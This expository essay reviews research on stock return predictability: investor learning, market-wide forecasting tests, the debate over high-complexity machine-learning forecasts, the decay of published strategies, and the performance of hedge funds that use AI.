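$$r_{t+1} = X(I-\Gamma_t)g \;-\; X\Gamma_t(X'X)^{-1}X'\bar e_t \;+\; e_{t+1}$$

The matrix $\Gamma_t$ measures how far investors trust past data. The first part arises because investors shrink their estimates and so react too little to the true coefficients. The second arises because they react too much to $\bar e_t$, the average luck of past periods, which they cannot fully separate from real effects. The third part is new luck. Less shrinkage would reduce the first part but increase the second, so investors choose the amount of shrinkage that best balances the two.

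For uncorrelated characteristics on a common scale, $\Gamma_t$ is $t/(t + J/(N\theta))$. With as many characteristics as companies, $\theta = 1$ and one period of data, $\Gamma_t$ equals one half. Suppose a company with many patents grew by 2 dollars more than a similar company with few. Investors add half of that, 1 dollar, to its price. If the true effect is 1.60 dollars, the company is 60 cents too cheap, and if it is 40 cents, the company is 60 cents too expensive. Both are equally likely given what investors know. Ten years later an analyst can see which was true, and will find that patents "predicted" returns.

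One such error would be hard to distinguish from luck, but hundreds together are not. If investors had known the coefficients, the squared t-statistic of each characteristic would average 1 in the analyst's regression. With uncorrelated characteristics it averages

$$1 + \frac{1}{t + J/(N\theta)}$$

With 1,000 companies, 500 characteristics, four periods of learning and $\theta = 1$, this is 1.22. The 500 squared t-statistics then add up to about 611 on average, which is above the standard test's threshold of 553 for finding returns predictable. The same formula gives the results below.

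| Characteristics, for 1,000 companies | Variation in returns due to investors' errors | Chance that the test finds predictability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 48% |
| 500 | 10% | 94% |

If investors knew the coefficients, the test would have a 5 percent chance of finding predictability. Martin and Nagel's simulations, with randomly drawn characteristics, match this calculation. After four periods, the test found predictability more than 90 percent of the time when there were over half as many characteristics as companies. As the numbers of characteristics ($J$) and companies ($N$) grow together, the chance of finding predictability approaches 100 percent.

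Correcting for multiple tests does not solve the problem. Martin and Nagel also simulated researchers who each tested one characteristic, with thresholds that should have kept the chance of 20 or more false discoveries at 5 percent. The actual chance of 20 or more discoveries was 25 percent with 50 characteristics and 80 percent with nearly 1,000. The correction removes results that are due to chance, but these patterns really are in the returns, and the analyst wrongly assumes that investors could have seen them at the time.

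### Why out-of-sample tests keep their meaning

An analyst who forecasts the next period using only data available today has no advantage over the investors in the model. Those investors have already used the same data as well as possible, so $E[r_{t+1} \mid I_t] = 0$, and any portfolio chosen with those data has an expected profit of zero. In the patent example, the analyst and the investors both learn after the second decade that patents were worth more than investors had thought, and the investors raise the price before the third decade begins.

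This expected profit of zero is an average over all the values the coefficients might have had. Real history has only one set of values, so a portfolio may make or lose money for a long time by chance. Martin and Nagel therefore recommend a wider margin of error than the usual test gives. They show that in their model, a pattern found in recent data has no expected profit in earlier periods. A published pattern that fails in newly collected older data may therefore have come from investors' learning rather than a researcher's search. The result for earlier periods may depend on the model's assumption that growth follows the same process in every period.

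To measure this gap in real data, Martin and Nagel forecast monthly US stock returns with 238 predictors based on each stock's returns and squared returns over roughly the previous ten years. Using a regression on the whole period from 1971 to 2019, they found several famous patterns, including momentum, the tendency of the past year's best-performing stocks to keep outperforming. In a presentation with the same title, Martin and Nagel (2020) reported that the R² of regressions on 20-year windows fell to about a third of its original value when the regressions were used to forecast later returns. In the published article, they found some out-of-sample predictability in the early decades but essentially none in recent years. This decline doesn't show that learning was the cause, because trading on published patterns could have had the same effect.

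The model assumes ideal investors, who know the relationship is linear, start with correct beliefs about the likely size of the coefficients and make the best use of every observation. Martin and Nagel also simulated investors who shrank their estimates too much, as people might if data were expensive or computers slow. These investors gave too little weight to useful information, so an analyst could forecast returns out of sample, more so when there were many characteristics. A modern method may succeed on old data for this reason, and Timmermann and Granger's definition of efficiency allows for that. When investors shrank their estimates too little, the analyst's forecasts tended to have the wrong sign.

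## Forecasting the return of the whole stock market

Economists have tested forecasts of the whole market's return for decades. Each month the forecaster predicts one number, the return on a broad share index minus the return on cash. An investor who could predict it would hold more shares before good months and more cash before bad ones. The main difficulty is a shortage of data, because even a century of monthly returns contains only 1,200 observations.

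### Variance ratios

Lo and MacKinlay's test of the random walk, which they published in 1988 as *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks*, works for any number of weeks $q$:

$$VR(q) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(r_t + \dots + r_{t+q-1})}{q\,\operatorname{Var}(r_t)} = 1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{q-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{q}\right)\rho_k$$

Here $\rho_k$ is the correlation between returns $k$ weeks apart. In a random walk these correlations are all zero, so the ratio is 1. A ratio above 1 means returns tend to continue in the same direction, and a ratio below 1 means they tend to reverse.

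"Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks" (Lo and MacKinlay, 1988) rejected the random walk using weekly returns from September 1962 to December 1985. Under a random walk, the variance ratio would be 1 at every horizon. For the equal-weighted index, the two-week ratio was 1.30, about the same as in Lo's longer sample, and the four-week ratio was 1.64. A correlation of 0.30 between one week's return and the next would raise the four-week ratio only to 1.45, so returns two or three weeks apart must also have been correlated.

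Part of the pattern arises because some recorded prices are out of date. If a small company's shares last traded on Thursday, Friday's news doesn't affect their recorded price until the following week, and nobody can buy at the old price in the meantime. Lo and MacKinlay calculated that infrequent trading could not plausibly explain a correlation as high as 0.30. But the pattern was again much weaker in the value-weighted index, which matters more to an investor choosing between the whole market and cash.

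### Valuation ratios

Other economists looked for predictability over months and years. The usual method is a regression of the market's excess return on a predictor $x$:

$$r_{t+1} = a + b\,x_t + e_{t+1}$$

The best-known predictor is the dividend yield, which is the index's dividends divided by its price. If dividends grow at a constant rate $g$ and investors earn a constant return $R$, the yield equals $R - g$. Suppose the yield is 5 percent and dividends grow by 4 percent a year, so investors earn 9 percent. If the yield then falls to 3 percent, either dividends will grow faster or investors will earn less. The same reasoning applies to other valuation ratios, such as earnings divided by price.

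In 1988 Eugene Fama and Kenneth French reported that dividend yields explained less than 5 percent of the variance of monthly and quarterly returns, but often more than 25 percent of the variance of returns over two to four years. The long-run figure is less impressive than it looks, because a high yield usually lasts for many months and its small monthly effects add up. A predictor that explained 0.5 percent of the variance of monthly returns and stayed constant for three years would explain about 15 percent of the variance of returns over those three years.

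Returns over long periods also provide few independent observations. Sixty years contain only twenty separate three-year periods. Researchers can measure a new three-year return every month, but as Pesaran explains, overlapping returns are correlated even if the underlying returns are not.

Short samples can also make valuation ratios appear to predict returns when they don't. In a short sample, a high dividend yield seems to fall back to normal faster than it really does. Because the yield falls when prices rise, high yields then seem to come before rising prices. Robert Stambaugh calculated the size of this bias in 1999. With twenty years of monthly data and a correlation of 0.99 between successive months' yields, a yield 10 percent above normal would appear to add about 0.17 percentage points to the next month's return, even if it had no true effect.

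### The past average is hard to beat

In *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (2008), Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal tested the best-known predictors, including valuation ratios, interest rates, inflation and the extra yield on risky corporate bonds. They compared each predictor's out-of-sample forecasts with the past average return.

Most of the predictors forecast returns less accurately than the average of past returns did. Welch and Goyal concluded that the models had predicted poorly for thirty years and would not have helped an investor who had only the information available at the time. Much of the apparent success in earlier studies came from the oil crisis of 1973 to 1975.

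A predictor can forecast worse than the past average even if its relationship with returns is real, because the forecaster has to estimate the slope $b$. The error in that estimate adds about $1/T$ of the variance of returns to the squared forecast error, where $T$ is the number of observations. With twenty years of monthly data, this is 0.42 percent, which offsets most of the gain from a true R² of 0.5 percent. With ten years, it is 0.83 percent, so the past average forecasts better.

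Goyal, Welch and Athanasse Zafirov repeated the exercise with data to the end of 2021, adding 29 variables from 26 papers published since the first study. More than a third of the new variables no longer predicted returns even within the sample, which leaves at most 19. About half of these did poorly out of sample, and only a small number did reasonably well on both tests. One or two of 29 useless variables would pass the in-sample test by luck alone. But researchers had chosen these variables because they worked on much of the same data, so the number that passed is weak evidence of real predictability.

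### What a small R² is worth

In 2008, John Campbell and Samuel Thompson replied to Welch and Goyal that many predictors do beat the past average if the forecaster uses common sense, ignoring any slope with the wrong sign and never predicting that shares will do worse than cash. They showed that the resulting R², though tiny, can still be valuable.

Let the market's excess return be $\mu + x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$, where $\mu$ is its average and $x_t$ is the part that the investor can forecast. A mean-variance investor, who likes a high average return and dislikes variance, puts a fraction of wealth into shares equal to the expected excess return divided by $\gamma$ times the variance, where $\gamma$ measures risk aversion. Without a forecast, the expected excess return on the investor's wealth is

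$$\frac{\mu^2}{\gamma\sigma^2} = \frac{S^2}{\gamma}$$

where $S$ is the market's Sharpe ratio. With the forecast, the investor holds more when $x_t$ is high. The forecast explains a share $R^2$ of the variance and leaves $(1-R^2)\sigma^2$ as risk, so the average becomes

$$\frac{E[(\mu+x_t)^2]}{\gamma(1-R^2)\sigma^2} = \frac{S^2+R^2}{\gamma(1-R^2)}$$

The proportional gain is therefore

$$\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}\cdot\frac{1+S^2}{S^2}$$

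An annual Sharpe ratio of 0.4 gives a monthly $S^2$ of 0.16/12, or 0.0133. A monthly R² of 0.5 percent then raises the investor's expected excess return by (0.005/0.995) × (1.0133/0.0133), or about 38 percent. If $\gamma$ is 3, the return rises from 5.3 to 7.4 percent a year. The gain is this large because an R² of 0.5 percent is large relative to the market's monthly $S^2$ of 1.33 percent.

Some of the gain comes from taking more risk. The standard deviation of the investor's wealth rises by about 18 percent, so at equal risk the expected return would rise by only about 18 percent. If the market's volatility is 20 percent a year, the investor holds an average of 67 percent of wealth in shares. This rises to 108 percent when the forecast is one standard deviation above normal and falls to 26 percent when it is one standard deviation below. The investor bets against the market in about one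 month in twenty.

The calculation assumes that the investor can borrow and bet against shares freely, pays no trading costs, faces constant volatility, and knows the true relationship between the predictor and returns. The last assumption is the hardest to meet. A forecast with a true R² of 0.5 percent needs about 64 years of monthly data before its t-statistic reaches 1.96 on average.

### More parameters than observations

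These regressions assume a straight-line relationship, but a high dividend yield might, for example, predict high returns only when interest rates are low. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022) argues that forecasters should use models flexible enough to find such relationships, even if the models have far more parameters than observations.

They started with 15 standard predictors and turned them into as many as 12,000 random features. To make two features, the computer draws a random weight for each predictor, adds up the weighted predictors, and takes the sine and cosine of the result:

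$$\sin(\gamma w'x_t), \qquad \cos(\gamma w'x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ contains the predictors, $w$ the random weights, and $\gamma$ is now a fixed number that sets how quickly the waves rise and fall. Enough of these waves, added in the right proportions, can approximate any smooth relationship between the predictors and returns. Ridge regression chooses the proportions $\beta$ by minimizing

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (r_{t+1} - s_t'\beta)^2 + z\sum_j \beta_j^2$$

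where $s_t$ contains the features. The second term penalizes large coefficients, and a larger $z$ shrinks them more.

With 12 months of data and 12,000 features, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the past perfectly. As $z$ approaches zero, the regression approaches the perfect fit whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum. Suppose two features both equal 1 in a month when the market returned 2 percent. Coefficients of 2 and 0 fit perfectly, and so do 1 and 1. The squares add up to 4 for the first pair and 2 for the second, so the regression approaches 1 and 1. With exactly 12 features for 12 months, there is usually only one perfect fit, and its coefficients can be enormous. Adding more features allows perfect fits with smaller coefficients, which makes the forecasts less extreme.

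Kelly and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, expected accuracy and trading performance keep improving as the analyst adds features, even after the features outnumber the observations. In US data from 1926 to 2020, their strategies had annualized Sharpe ratios up to 0.47 higher than holding the market, with a t-statistic near 3. The strategies also reduced their holdings before 14 of 15 recessions.

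Most of these models had a strongly negative out-of-sample R². Kelly and colleagues reply that forecasts can point in the right direction and still have a negative R² because they are too large. For instance, tripling the size of a forecast with a true R² of 0.5 percent lowers its R² to −1.5 percent. Trading on that forecast would still be profitable if the positions were scaled down. The argument is correct, but forecasts with no signal can also have a negative R², so the case for these models depends on their trading profits.

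### Where the profits came from

According to Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, the models earned those profits without learning anything about the predictors. When a regression of this kind has more features than observations, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns in the training data:

$$\hat r_{t+1} = \sum_{k=0}^{11} w_{t,k}\,r_{t-k}$$

The weight on each past return depends mainly on how similar the predictors just before it were to the current ones. With very many random features, the similarity of two months is approximately $\exp(-2d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between their predictors. This similarity is about 0.82 when $d^2$ is 0.1 and 0.14 when $d^2$ is 1.

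Given a century of data, the method would find earlier periods that resembled the present and average the returns that followed. With only 12 months, the most similar month is nearly always the latest one, because dividend yields and interest rates change slowly. The forecast is therefore high when the market has recently risen. When the predictors are volatile, all past months look less similar to the present, so their weights shrink. The result resembles a momentum rule for the whole market that takes smaller positions in volatile periods.

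Nagel built such a rule directly. It gives the latest monthly return a weight of 12/78, the one before it 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, then divides the weighted sum by the recent variance of the predictors. The table gives t-statistics for each strategy's alpha after adjusting for its exposure to the market.

| Data | 12,000 random features | Simple momentum rule |
|---|---|---|
| Actual data | 2.42 | 3.68 |
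| Predictors with randomly reversed surprises | 2.16 | 3.68 |
| Artificial returns that tend to reverse | −1.84 | −4.10 |

The second row is the strongest evidence against the claim that the large model learned from its predictors. Nagel randomly switched the sign of each predictor's monthly surprises, which destroyed most of the information about future returns but preserved the predictors' persistence and volatility. The large model did almost as well as before. In the third test, a model that could learn from 12 months of data should have profited from the reversals, since last month's return was one of its predictors. Instead it made a loss, though not quite a statistically significant one. On the actual data, controlling for the simple rule removed about two thirds of the large model's alpha, and the t-statistic of the remainder was only 0.95.

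Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, found that the past average return predicted returns more accurately than the models with almost no shrinkage. The models' error fell as the number of features grew far beyond the number of observations, but this also happens when returns are completely unpredictable, because the forecasts become less extreme. The falling error is therefore not evidence that the models learned to predict returns.

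Guo and colleagues also point out that the number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity. A model with 1,000 features and a huge penalty is simpler than an ordinary regression on 15 predictors, because the penalty shrinks its slopes almost to zero. If the model has an intercept, its forecast is then roughly the past average return. Elmore and Strauss (2025) report a correlation of 97.5 percent between the forecasts of a heavily penalized model and the average return over the past twelve months.

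Kelly and colleagues left out the intercept. When Guo and colleagues centered the features on their averages, which has the same effect as including one, the forecasting power disappeared. Guo's team and Nagel both found that the strategy succeeded mostly before the mid-1970s.

Malamud and Kelly answered their critics in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025), which concludes that the challenges "have little bearing" on the original theory or findings. The paper distinguishes a model's nominal complexity from its effective complexity and argues for combining many models. Another critic, Daniel Buncic, had found that the advantage of large models disappears if the analyst first averages the forecasts from many random draws of the features. Malamud and Kelly reply that an average of many small models is itself a large model.

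They also ran a placebo test with artificial predictors that moved as slowly as the real ones, and the strategy failed. But the artificial predictors had constant volatility, so, as Nagel notes, the model could no longer distinguish turbulent periods from calm ones. The failure is therefore not good evidence of learning. Nagel's own test preserved the changes in volatility, and the strategy still worked. This makes the momentum explanation more convincing for models trained on 12 months of data. It doesn't refute the theorem, and Nagel accepts that large models may be useful with enough data.

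### How much can random features learn?

In *Is sophistication a panacea?*, Laguerre (2026) calculates when a ridge regression on random features predicts returns better than a forecast of zero. This depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the predictable part of returns divided by the variance of the rest. For each amount of shrinkage, there is a minimum ratio below which the model does worse than the zero forecast. The model always does worse if the signal is spread evenly over all the patterns that the features can represent. It can do better only if the signal is stronger in the broad patterns, which are easier to estimate.

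Using monthly US data from 1930 to 2020, Laguerre estimated a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.68 percent. This is close to the R² in Campbell and Thompson's example, so the signal would be valuable to someone who knew it. With a signal this weak, some shrinkage is essential, whereas the most striking results of Kelly and colleagues used near-zero penalties. Laguerre calculated a minimum penalty of about 0.0013 if the relationship stays the same, and about 0.14 if nearly all of the signal may disappear after training.

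Laguerre then traded on the forecasts from 1990 to 2020, using ten years of training data and 600 features. For a fairly cautious investor who could neither borrow nor bet against shares, the strategy was worth as much as a safe return of 7.25 percent a year, against 2.62 percent for the benchmark. But the benchmark investor always expects shares to return zero, so under these restrictions they hold only Treasury bills. Shares did much better than bills over those three decades, and an investor who just held shares would also have beaten this benchmark. Comparing the forecasts with the past average return, as Welch and Goyal did, would show whether they added anything.

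### Predictability that nobody can learn

Poor forecasts don't prove that returns are unpredictable. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, divide the squared error of a forecast $\hat f_t$ into two parts:

$$E[(r_{t+1}-\hat f_t)^2] = E[(f_t-\hat f_t)^2] + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

Here $f_t$ is the best possible forecast from the predictors. The first part comes from the forecaster's failure to find $f_t$, and the second is noise that nobody could predict.

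In a ridge regression, the forecast is a weighted sum of past returns, so it includes a weighted sum of past noise. This contributes an error of about $\sigma_\varepsilon^2 L$, where $L$ is the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the test period. Chen and colleagues call $L$ the limits-to-learning gap. It depends only on the predictors and the method. The total error must be at least $\sigma_\varepsilon^2(1+L)$ in a large sample, which gives a lower bound on the true R²:

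$$R^2_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{R^2_{\text{OOS}} + L}{1+L}$$

In this formula, R² compares the forecast with a forecast of zero. A forecaster who predicts the average of the last 12 returns gives each one a weight of 1/12, so $L$ is 12 × (1/12)², or 8.3 percent. If returns were pure noise around zero, the forecaster's R² would be about −8.3 percent. If the R² is instead −3 percent, the forecast has done better than it would have on noise, and the true R² must be at least (−0.03 + 0.083)/1.083, or about 5 percent.

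Chen and colleagues trained models with up to 20,000 random features on data from 1933 to 1989 and tested them on data from 1990 to 2024. For the market's excess return, they estimated a lower bound on the R² of the best possible forecast. At 95 percent confidence, the bound was 19 percent with one type of feature and 9 percent with another, but the best models they tried achieved an R² of only 1 or 2 percent. For some other series, the bound was closer to what the models achieved. For the Treasury bill rate, both were 10 percent.

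There are good reasons to doubt the figure for the stock market. The proof assumes that the noise in returns is independent of the predictors at all dates, but a surprise rise in prices lowers the dividend yield, and last month's return is one of the predictors. The paper's simulations generate the noise separately from the predictors, so they don't test this problem. Chen and colleagues also subtracted the average of the previous 36 months from each return. Since that average is known in advance, this step would make about 2.7 percent of the variance predictable even if the original returns were pure noise. Laguerre's estimate of the signal, from similar data, is almost thirty times smaller than the higher bound.

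If the true monthly R² were 20 percent, an investor who knew the relationship could earn an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.7, compared with 0.4 for the market in Campbell and Thompson's example. Investors would compete to exploit such an opportunity if they could find it, but they have the same short history to work with as the researchers.

For example, suppose the economy can be in any of 1,000 equally likely conditions. In half of them the market's expected excess return for the next month is 1 percent, and in the other half it is −1 percent. Monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5 percent around these values, so the true R² is 3.8 percent. Nobody knows which conditions are in which half, but someone who did could earn an average of 1 percent a month by betting for or against the market.

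In more than half of all months, an investor with fifty years of data faces a condition that has never occurred before, and can only guess. If the condition has occurred once before, betting that the market will move in the same direction again is right about the sign of the expected return 58 percent of the time. Over all months, the investor earns an average of about 0.08 percent a month. Trading costs of 0.1 percent a month would turn that into a loss.

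## What happens to a strategy once others use it

If the argument from competition is right, a real pattern in returns should shrink as more traders learn about it and trade on it. Academic journals offer a way to test this, because once an article describes a profitable pattern, anyone can read how to exploit it. The pattern's profits should therefore fall after publication.

Most of these articles compare stocks with one another instead of forecasting the whole market. Researchers rank stocks by a characteristic, such as how fast a company's assets have grown. They then simulate a long-short portfolio, buying the stocks at the favorable end of the ranking and shorting those at the other end. Shorting means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price.

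### Before and after publication

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) collected 97 predictors from 80 studies, all of which used public data. For each predictor, they formed a portfolio that bought the best-ranked fifth of stocks and shorted the worst-ranked fifth, and they followed these portfolios until 2013.

| Period | Average length | Average monthly return |
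|---|---|---|
| Original study's sample | 323 months | 0.582% |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% |

A regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier record puts the decline at 0.150 percentage points a month between the end of the sample and publication, and at 0.337 points after publication. These are 26 and 58 percent of the original 0.582 percent. (The averages in the table give 31 and 55 percent because they weight the predictors differently.)

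The possible reasons for a decline would show up at different times:

| Explanation | When the sample ends | When the article appears |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern was luck | Profit disappears | No further change |
| The profit rewards risk | No change | No change |
| Traders learn of a mispricing | No change | Profit shrinks |
| Trading becomes cheaper | Profit shrinks over the years, whatever the date of the article | Same |

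The original researchers could not have searched data from after their samples, so luck in their searches cannot have raised the later returns. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat the 26 percent decline as the most that luck could explain. Some of that decline may have come from traders acting on drafts, which appeared online about a year before the journal article on average. They estimate that traders who learned from the research account for at least the other 32 percentage points.

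After publication, the number of shares traded in these stocks also rose by 18.7 percent, after adjusting for the general growth in trading. Before publication, short sellers borrowed slightly more of the stocks with low predicted returns than of those with high predicted returns, a difference of 0.14 percent of the companies' shares. After publication, the difference grew to 0.46 percent.

Which portfolios moved together also changed after publication. Before publication, a portfolio gained about 0.75 percent when other unpublished ones gained 1 percent, and it hardly responded to published ones. After publication, it gained about 0.64 percent when other published portfolios gained 1 percent, and its link with unpublished ones almost disappeared. One would expect this if the same funds were trading all the published patterns at once. This change is the hardest of these findings to explain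 by luck in the original searches. Swedroe reports in *Published Results Impact Future Results* that Calluzzo, Moneta and Topaloglu also concluded that trading by institutions and the publication of patterns both help to correct prices.

The publication date is only a rough guide to when traders learned of a pattern. Wiggins (2016), in a review of the study, notes that Alfred Cowles and Herbert Jones wrote about trends in stock prices in 1937, while a well-known article on a similar kind of momentum appeared in 2012. If traders already knew a pattern, publishing it would change little, and the test would understate how much their trading had reduced the profit.

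### How much of the decline was luck?

The division into 26 and 32 points is uncertain. In McLean and Pontiff's 2013 draft, which covered 82 predictors, the declines were about 10 percent before publication and 35 percent after it. The period between the end of a study's sample and its publication is also short, so Chen and Zimmermann (2022) calculate in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* that luck could account for anything from 0 to 46 percent of the original profits.

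They use timing to narrow this range. A profit that came from luck should disappear as soon as the sample ends. In their set of 207 predictors, 74 percent of the profit remained over the first three years after the sample, while studies of later years find that only about half remained. Luck cannot explain a decline that begins years after the sample ends, so expected returns must have changed. McLean and Pontiff's yearly estimates are noisy but fit this. Profits in the first year after the sample were as high as before, and lowest in the third and fourth years after publication.

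The size of the published t-statistics allows a more precise estimate of the share of returns due to luck. Luck alone gives t-statistics a variance of 1. If the t-statistics of all the predictors researchers tried had a variance of 9 around zero, luck would account for about a ninth of a typical result, or 11 percent. Chen and Zimmermann report estimates of 10 to 15 percent from models of this kind that also allow for unpublished tests. Changes in the market would then account for 43 to 48 percentage points of the 58 percent decline.

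The estimate may still overstate how much traders removed. In Martin and Nagel's model, investors who are learning leave patterns in returns that also vanish when the sample ends, and a correction for luck does not remove these patterns.

### Did publication cause the change?

Over these decades, data became easier to get, trading costs fell and hedge funds grew, so profits might have shrunk even without publication. McLean and Pontiff tested this by comparing published and unpublished predictors in the same month. The decline after publication was still 0.310 percentage points, or 53 percent.

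This comparison favors the unpublished predictors because many of them were still in their original samples, and researchers had selected them for doing well in those months. Predictors between the end of the sample and publication don't have this advantage, and their returns were 0.179 points lower than in the sample. The further decline after publication is 0.131 points, or 23 percent of the original return instead of 32 percent.

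*Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) compared published predictors with patterns that a computer found without any theory. The study combined 242 items, mostly from company accounts, into about 29,000 ratios, such as the change in inventories divided by last year's sales. For each of about 200 published predictors, it selected every ratio with a t-statistic above 2 in the same years as the original study, usually about 6,000 ratios. After the original sample periods ended, the published predictors kept 53 percent of their original return and the selected ratios kept 51 percent.

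Publication could have reduced the profits from the mined ratios too, because many of them resemble published predictors. A trader who shorts companies with fast-growing assets will also short many with fast-growing inventories, and so reduce the profit from both patterns. The similar declines therefore don't rule out an effect of publication, but they are much stronger evidence that an economic explanation in a journal does little to make a pattern last.

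Luck alone does not explain the mined patterns. When the researchers formed portfolios from the letters in companies' ticker symbols and selected those with high t-statistics, these portfolios earned an average return of about zero after the sample period.

Chen and colleagues also looked for the ratios that would have stood out to someone searching in 1980. The table shows the later return on four groups of these ratios as a percentage of their return from 1963 to 1980.

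| Ratios based on the change in | 1981–2004 | 2005–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | 105% | 34% |
| Inventories | 122% | 28% |
| Long-term debt | 143% | 36% |
| Money owed by customers | 59% | 41% |

Returns on most of these patterns did not decline for more than two decades, then fell. Articles on inventory growth and company investment appeared in 2002 and 2004, so publication could explain the timing, but cheaper data and trading could explain it equally well. In a regression that allows for a general decline after 2004, returns fall by about 60 percent of their original level, and whether a month comes after the end of a predictor's original sample makes almost no further difference. The margin of error is wide, though, and the two effects are hard to separate because most of the months after 2004 also come after the original samples.

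In the same study, the 36 predictors that their discoverers attributed to risk lost about 71 percent of their return after the sample period, compared with 42 percent for the others. The difference between the groups is only marginally significant, but the decline among the 36 is not in doubt. It is surprising if rewards for risk are expected to survive publication. Either researchers mistook mispricing for risk, or the rewards for those risks changed.

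### Which patterns fade most

If traders cause the decline, patterns that are easy to trade should fade most. Falck, Rej and Thesmar tested this in *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021) with 72 published predictors, leaving out 12 whose original results they could not reproduce well. (Falck and Rej work at Capital Fund Management, an investment firm.) Sharpe ratios fell by 43 percent on average after publication.

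The year of publication explained 30 percent of the differences in how much predictors' Sharpe ratios declined. Each later year of publication raised the loss by about 5 percentage points, so a predictor from 2005 would lose about 50 points more of its Sharpe ratio than one from 1995. Signs of overfitting, the tendency of a complicated rule to match accidents in its sample, explained another 15 percent. These included the number of steps needed to calculate the predictor and how much its success depended on a few observations. Measures of how easily traders could exploit a pattern, such as the size of the companies involved, explained almost nothing more.

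This is inconclusive evidence against the competition argument, because the year of publication could reflect either cause. Later researchers had searched the same data more often, and later traders could respond faster. Company size is also a crude measure of how many traders use a pattern and how much they invest. The result does weaken one piece of McLean and Pontiff's evidence. They found higher returns after publication in portfolios of risky stocks that were expensive to trade, as the model of competition predicts. But most of those portfolios had also earned more before publication, so the finding shows how much profit was left and is little evidence of how much publication removed.

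Researchers found most of these patterns in US data, so foreign markets provide another test. A pattern that appeared in US stocks by luck should not produce profits in Japan. Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller studied more than 200 patterns in the US and 38 other countries from 1980 to 2015, and found a reliable decline in profits after publication only in the US. The survival of profits abroad suggests that the patterns were more than luck, and that barriers to trading kept investors from exploiting them in some markets. The comparison can't establish that publication caused the US decline, since cheaper trading and the growth of hedge funds may also have affected the US first.

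A strategy can have a lower Sharpe ratio in one country than in another because it holds fewer stocks there and is less diversified. If all the risk is specific to individual companies, the Sharpe ratio is proportional to the square root of the number of stocks. A strategy with a ratio of 1 on 3,000 stocks would then have a ratio of 0.41 on 500, even if its forecasts were equally good. Falck and colleagues found that Sharpe ratios abroad were about 90 percent lower than in the original US samples, but only 25 to 50 percent lower after adjusting for the number of stocks.

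### Hedge funds that use machine learning

A machine-learning fund can search for new predictors when the profits from old ones fade, so its advantage might last longer than that of a single predictor. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, tested this on hedge funds, lightly regulated funds for institutions and wealthy investors. They examined the strategy descriptions of 7,896 US funds, with returns from 2005 to 2024, and counted a fund as AI-driven only if its description mentioned specific AI techniques for making predictions or trading signals.

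*Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that AI-driven funds earned about 50 basis points a month more than other hedge funds before 2017. After that, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The monthly advantage shrank by about 6 basis points a year. Funds that had adopted AI early lost their advantage too, so weaker newcomers don't fully explain the decline.

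AI-driven funds also earned about 35 basis points a month more than funds that the same firms ran without AI. This makes it less likely that the AI funds did well only because better firms ran them. It doesn't show that the advantage lasted, because an advantage of 70 basis points in the first half of the period and none in the second would also average 35.

The University of Melbourne's *AI-driven investing* concludes that AI funds are not losing their advantage by copying one strategy. The AI funds' returns had an average correlation of only 0.021 with one another, compared with 0.124 among other funds with similar strategies. This finding is tentative because an August 2025 draft of the paper reported the opposite, that AI funds moved together more than other funds did.

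Even if the newer figure is right, a low average correlation does not rule out competition for the same patterns. Suppose 99 funds form 33 groups of three, with identical trades within each group and unrelated trades between groups. The average correlation over all pairs is then 0.02, even though every fund makes the same trades as two others. In the model of competition without trading costs, three traders who know the same pattern each earn a quarter of what one of them would earn if no one else knew it.

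The competitors may also have been funds that never mentioned AI. A firm as secretive as Renaissance might use machine learning without describing it, and the study would then count its funds as non-AI. As more such firms adopted the methods, the measured difference between the groups would shrink even if machine learning remained useful. This seems more plausible than crowding among the labeled funds alone, because those funds managed only about 12 billion dollars in 2024 and most traded in large, liquid markets, where such a sum is unlikely to move prices much.

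### Hedge funds that use ChatGPT

Generative AI seems to have produced a new advantage. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied 644 hedge fund firms from 2016 to the third quarter of 2024. Few firms disclose whether they use ChatGPT, so the researchers inferred it from the lists of US stocks that large investors must file each quarter.

The researchers gave ChatGPT transcripts of companies' earnings calls and asked it 14 questions about each one, such as whether the company expected to hire more people. Each answer became a score between −1 and 1. The researchers then ran two regressions for each investment firm in each quarter. The first explained changes in the firm's holdings with ordinary data such as company size, profitability and past returns, and the second added the 14 scores. They used the increase in R² to measure how much the firm relied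 on generative AI.

Adoption rose from an estimated 21 percent of firms in 2022 to close to 60 percent in 2024. These estimates exclude likely false positives and come from a statistical test of whether the scores improved the explanation. A survey of hedge funds found a similar trend.

After ChatGPT's underlying model became available in 2022, a hedge fund firm at the 75th percentile of reliance on it earned 2 to 4 percent a year more than one at the 25th, after adjusting for common risks. There was no such difference before. Earlier drafts of the study put the gain at 3 to 5 percent and 1.8 to 3.5 percent. Investment firms without hedge funds showed no reliable gain, and neither did small, young or less active hedge fund firms. The gain was much larger at firms that had hired AI specialists before ChatGPT's release. A cheap tool can therefore still give an advantage if few firms have the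 skill to use it.

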